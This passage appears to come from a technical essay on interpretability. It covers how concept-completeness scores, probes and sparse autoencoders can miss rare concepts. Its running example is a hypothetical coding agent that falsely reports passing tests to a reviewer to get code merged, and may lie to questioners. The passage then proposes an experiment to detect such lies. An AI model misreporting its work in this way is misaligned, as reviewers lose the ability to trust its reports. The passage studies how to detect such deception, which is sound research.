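A high score can also mislead, because a concept's score may carry more information than its name suggests. If the score for "report" is slightly higher when the report is false, the small network can use that difference. Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) used bird pictures to test models that allow leakage. Some of these models did not respond properly when researchers corrected their concept scores by hand if the list of concepts was incomplete. They did respond with the full list of 112 concepts, though some only slightly. Rounding each concept score to yes or no would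 remove much of the leakage.

*CBM-Bench* (2026) tests completeness in models built to predict from a set of learned concepts. It deletes concepts, starting with the most useful, and records how quickly accuracy falls. For most models, accuracy dropped sharply after a few deletions, which the paper treats as a sign of high completeness. The result shows that a few concepts provide much of the evidence for these models' predictions. But in a model that wasn't built to predict from such a set, deleting the listed concepts would reveal little about the unlisted ones.

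### A nearly complete list that misses every lie

Take 10,000 steps by the coding agent, of which 5,000 are edits, 4,980 are true reports and 20 are false reports. An auditor tries to predict which of the three the agent did at each step, using only the labels "editing" and "reporting". The best strategy is to predict a true report at every reporting step, which is right for 9,980 steps in total. Always predicting an edit would be right for half of them. The completeness score is therefore

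η = (0.998 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.996

even though the labels never identify a false report.

A formula in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) makes the reason clear. For a single yes-or-no concept c and a yes-or-no output h, coded as +1 and −1, the main term of the completeness score becomes

S = ½ + ½ Σ Pr(c = ℓ) · |E[h | c = ℓ]|

where the sum covers the two values of c. Let h be +1 for a true report and −1 for a false one, and apply the formula to the 5,000 reports. A concept that marks exactly the false reports scores 1. A concept that has nothing to do with honesty leaves the average of h at 0.992 in both groups, so it scores 0.996. The concept the auditor most needs adds only 0.004, because each group counts in proportion to its size.

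The auditor can fix this by calculating the score on equal numbers of true and false reports. The useless concept then scores 0 on Yeh and colleagues' scale, and the perfect one still scores 1. But the auditor must have thought to look for false reports, and must know which reports are false.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) sets a stricter standard. A set of concepts C is sufficient for an output Y if no other input feature X adds any information about Y once C is known, or I(Y; X | C) = 0. The labels "editing" and "reporting" fail this test because anything that reveals a false report adds a little information. The paper introduces the condition to make it practical to check whether a person's reasoning always matches a model's. With 100 yes-or-no features, a full check would otherwise cover about 10³⁰ combinations. But an auditor would have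 to estimate the information from a sample, and a sample without false reports would not show that a concept is missing.

### A guarantee about averages

For concepts that a method learns without labels, such as SAE features, there is a mathematical guarantee. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define a completeness error as the smallest average error that any function of the concepts can achieve in predicting the model's output. Unlike Yeh and colleagues, they compare the prediction with the model's own output instead of the correct answer. They prove that

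completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The fidelity error is how much the model's output changes when rebuilt activations replace the real ones. It is at most L times the reconstruction error, where L is the most that the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. An SAE that rebuilds activations well therefore has features that predict the output well.

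All these errors are root mean squares over a chosen set of inputs. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.1, the completeness error is at most 0.2. This bound still allows an error of 20 on one input in 10,000 if the errors on the others are zero, because √(20² / 10,000) = 0.2. The bound is of little use to an auditor if the agent lies on that one input.

On a standard image classifier, the fidelity error was about a quarter of its limit just before the final layer and about a tenth at an earlier point. The guarantee is therefore conservative as well as coarse. It also doesn't directly cover probes for concepts that a user has listed, because such probes can't reconstruct the activations. An auditor who uses a hand-made vocabulary has to measure its completeness by experiment.

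### Could the probe have learned anything?

Completeness depends on how accurately a method can read each concept, and a powerful probe may be accurate because it memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, check for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. Their main task was to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random type and used it wherever the word appeared. The language model, ELMo, could not have learned these random pairings, so the probe had to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

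| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but it learned the random labels nearly as well. Its accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo represents word types.

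Selectivity also depends on the activations. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which is all a probe needs to memorise random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Its prompting method reached 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

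For an agent, a step's position in a session may matter more than its words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help the model recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To account for this, one control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

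A deception probe for the coding agent needs the same control, because false reports tend to come at the end of a session, when the agent has finished editing. But no control task can detect a missing label, so even a highly selective probe for "code review" would miss the agent's purpose.

### What an SAE fails to rebuild

The usual measure for an SAE is explained variance, the same score that researchers use for NLAs:

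1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and x̄ is the average activation. Like completeness, this measure is weak at detecting missing rare concepts, because when an SAE misses a feature entirely, the added error is roughly proportional to how often the feature is active.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. The most common feature was active in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. If both were equally strong, missing the most common would add about 20,000 times as much error as missing the rarest. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were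 among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran a kind of control task on SAEs trained on real language models. They held either the feature directions or the patterns of activity at or near random values and trained the rest. The best of these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90. For causal editing, the scores were 0.73 for the restricted SAEs and 0.72 for the ordinary ones. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

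Explained variance can hide common content too. In many language models, a few extremely large activations make most of the variance lie along one direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the unexplained share of the variance, U, accordingly:

U_total = w · U_main + (1 − w) · U_rest

where w is the share of the variance along the main direction. If w is 0.99 and an SAE rebuilds that direction perfectly but misses 40% of the rest, U_total is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, and the SAE appears to explain 99.6% of the variance. The real figures can be more extreme. SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the main direction. Training the SAE with that direction removed, then adding it back afterwards, reduced the error in the rest by 33.9%.

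An auditor can also examine what the SAE missed. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector, x − x̂ (the activation minus its reconstruction). This suggests that SAEs miss whole groups of directions. Larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones, so an auditor can't rely on a larger SAE to capture what a smaller one misses. To check for a specific concept, such as "the agent believes that the tests failed", an auditor could train one probe on the reconstructions and another on the error vectors. If only the probe on the error vectors works, the SAE has left that belief out.

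Training data also affects coverage. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on text from a single field explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird pictures learned no separate feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had.

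An SAE can lack a feature for a general concept even when examples of it are common. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a large SAE can have separate features for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation. Similarly, an SAE could have features for exaggerated test results, exaggerated edits and exaggerated speed gains but none for misleading a reviewer.

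### Five vocabularies compared

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the property being tested. It shows directly whether a vocabulary can express a distinction, even one that is rare in ordinary use.

| Vocabulary | Labelled data it needs | Minimal pairs it separates | Agreement between annotators | Tests on agentic models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and topic words | Marked regions of pictures, or passages sorted by subject | A report about tests and one about documentation | Raters accepted 91% of human-written labels for units in one late image layer | Yes, for the contents of cells in a grid |
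| Verbs | Video frames or sentences labelled with actions | Running the tests and deleting them | Mixed, with disagreement about some verbs' meanings | Partly, for future moves and pushes in Sokoban |
| Frames with roles | Sentences marked with a situation and each participant's role | The agent telling the reviewer and the reviewer telling the agent | F-scores above 95 out of 100 for core roles and modifiers in native Chinese text | None known |
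| Proto-role properties | Ratings of each participant on a dozen or more questions | Misleading someone by choice and by accident | Kappa of 0.48 to 0.64 | None known |
| Attitudes with propositions | Situations in which someone knows what each participant believes and wants | A lie and an honest mistake, or the same report with two purposes | Unknown for beliefs and intentions | Partly, in sentences decoded from Claude's activations |

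The agreement figures use different scales, so they can't be used to rank the vocabularies. The F-scores come from *Semantic Role Labeling for Learner Chinese* (2018), which compared two annotators' PropBank-style labels. The annotators agreed best on the numbered core roles. They labelled reasons as modifiers, so agreement on purposes, which the auditor needs, may be lower than the overall figure.

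There is little evidence on verbs. *Automatic semantic role labeling on non-revised syntactic trees of journalistic texts* (2017) describes a Portuguese version of PropBank in which annotators disagreed about the meanings of one group of verbs, and therefore also about the participants and their roles. An auditor should expect similar disagreement over "report", "claim" and "mislead".

The kappa values for proto-role properties come from four colleagues who repeated part of Reisinger and colleagues' annotation. The lowest value was for someone who spoke English as a second language. A single annotator can also give consistently odd ratings. *Universal Decompositional Semantics on Universal Dependencies* (White, Reisinger and colleagues, 2016) points out that the original annotator rated a man as having been "used" when he was told about a fall in share prices. Its dataset leaves out two of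 the original questions, partly because annotators agreed poorly on them.

Software can already supply some of these ratings. Opitz and Frank's model scored an F1 of 93.4 out of 100 at predicting whether a participant was aware of taking part in an event, but it did much worse at predicting whether the event destroyed the participant. The awareness score is encouraging, but being aware of sending a message is different from being aware that the message misleads.

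The closest evidence on how well annotators agree about attitudes comes from emotions. In *GoodNewsEveryone* (2019), annotators of news headlines reached fair agreement on who felt an emotion, what caused it and whom it was directed at. They agreed most on who felt it, which usually took about two words to mark, and less on the cause, which took about seven. The content of a belief or intention is also a whole clause, so annotators may agree on it no better than on the cause of an emotion. Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by controlling what the agent reads, which gives them a good idea of what it believes.

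### A proposed test for the reviewer example

Nobody seems to have compared these five vocabularies on one agent. The following test is a proposal and has no results yet.

A coding agent repairs a bug, reads a test log and a note from the reviewer, and then writes its report. Researchers vary three things independently, which gives eight versions of each task:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
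|---|---|---|
| The agent's belief | The log shows that the tests passed | The log shows that they failed |
| The reviewer's belief | The note implies that the reviewer thinks they passed | The note implies that the reviewer thinks they failed |
| The purpose | The merge depends on the agent's report | The merge depends on an unrelated licence check |

In some sessions, the researchers also alter the log so that it doesn't match the real result, which separates the agent's belief from the truth. In another pair, they swap the participants, so the reviewer tells the agent that the tests passed.

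The researchers would train the probes on logs that use the word "failed" and test them on logs that show only "11 of 12" or an error code, so that the probes can't rely on the word.

The note changes the agent's incentive but may not change its purpose, so the researchers first have to check that the agent makes more false reports after a failed test when the merge depends on its report. If the rate doesn't change, the task can't test labels for purpose.

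Researchers would record activations just before the report, when the agent has read everything but has not yet made a claim. They would record them again at the end of "All tests passed" whenever the agent writes it, because verbs, frames and proto-role properties describe the act of reporting. If the agent lies in 30% of the sessions where it has a failed test and a reason to lie, collecting 200 lies would take about 670 such sessions.

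For each vocabulary, the researchers train probes on unrelated tasks, such as filling in spreadsheets or booking travel. They apply the probes to the coding sessions, round the answers to yes or no, and train a simple classifier to predict from them which version of the task the agent saw. Because the two versions are equally common, the completeness score is

η = (accuracy − 0.5) / 0.5

so an accuracy of 80% gives 0.6. With 200 pairs, guessing will usually be right between 45% and 55% of the time, which makes scores below 0.1 indistinguishable from 0. As a control, the researchers repeat the procedure with the version labels shuffled among sessions of similar length. They also train an unrestricted probe directly on the activations to find out how much information any vocabulary could have recovered.

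### Editing the beliefs and the goal

To test whether the agent uses what the probes detect, the researchers would edit its activations just before the report. They would do this in sessions where the log shows a failure and the merge depends on the report. Then, in a separate copy of each session, someone with no say in the merge would ask the agent two questions.

| Edit | False claims of a pass | "Did the tests pass?" | "What does the reviewer think?" |
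|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the agent's belief that the tests passed | More | More often "yes" | No change |
| Strengthen the belief that the reviewer thinks they failed | Fewer, if the agent expects disbelief | No change | More often "they failed" |
| Strengthen the goal of getting the code merged | More | No change | No change |

Two of the edits should increase false claims, so researchers can't distinguish a belief from a goal using the report alone. They can do so using the agent's answers, unless the agent also lies to the person asking. As in the Sokoban experiments, each edit has to work better than random vectors of the same size. The researchers should also try several strengths, because some edits to Claude had opposite effects at moderate and high strengths.

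The results could count against each vocabulary in different ways:

| Vocabulary | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Object and topic words | The unrestricted probe separates a pair, but the topic labels do not |
| Verbs | Probes for "inform" and "lie" give the same answers for sincere and insincere reports |
| Frames with roles | The probes miss the swap of participants, or detect it but miss changes in belief and purpose |
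| Proto-role properties | Ratings of choice and awareness for "mislead" are the same for lies and honest mistakes |
| Attitudes with propositions | The belief probe follows the log's wording, belief and goal probes respond to the same changes, or the edits work no better than random ones |

Topic words will almost certainly fail to separate the beliefs. If they succeed, the researchers should suspect that the two versions differ in wording. If the unrestricted probe fails as well, the result isn't evidence against any of the vocabularies, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or token.

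The same data can show whether something is missing from all five vocabularies. The researchers would take equal numbers of true and false reports and predict which are true, first with an unrestricted probe and then with the labels from all five vocabularies combined. If the probe is right 90% of the time and the labels 70%, the labels recover (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5), or half, of the probe's advantage over guessing. The other half would depend on something the labels don't capture, such as this agent's equivalent of the useless key.
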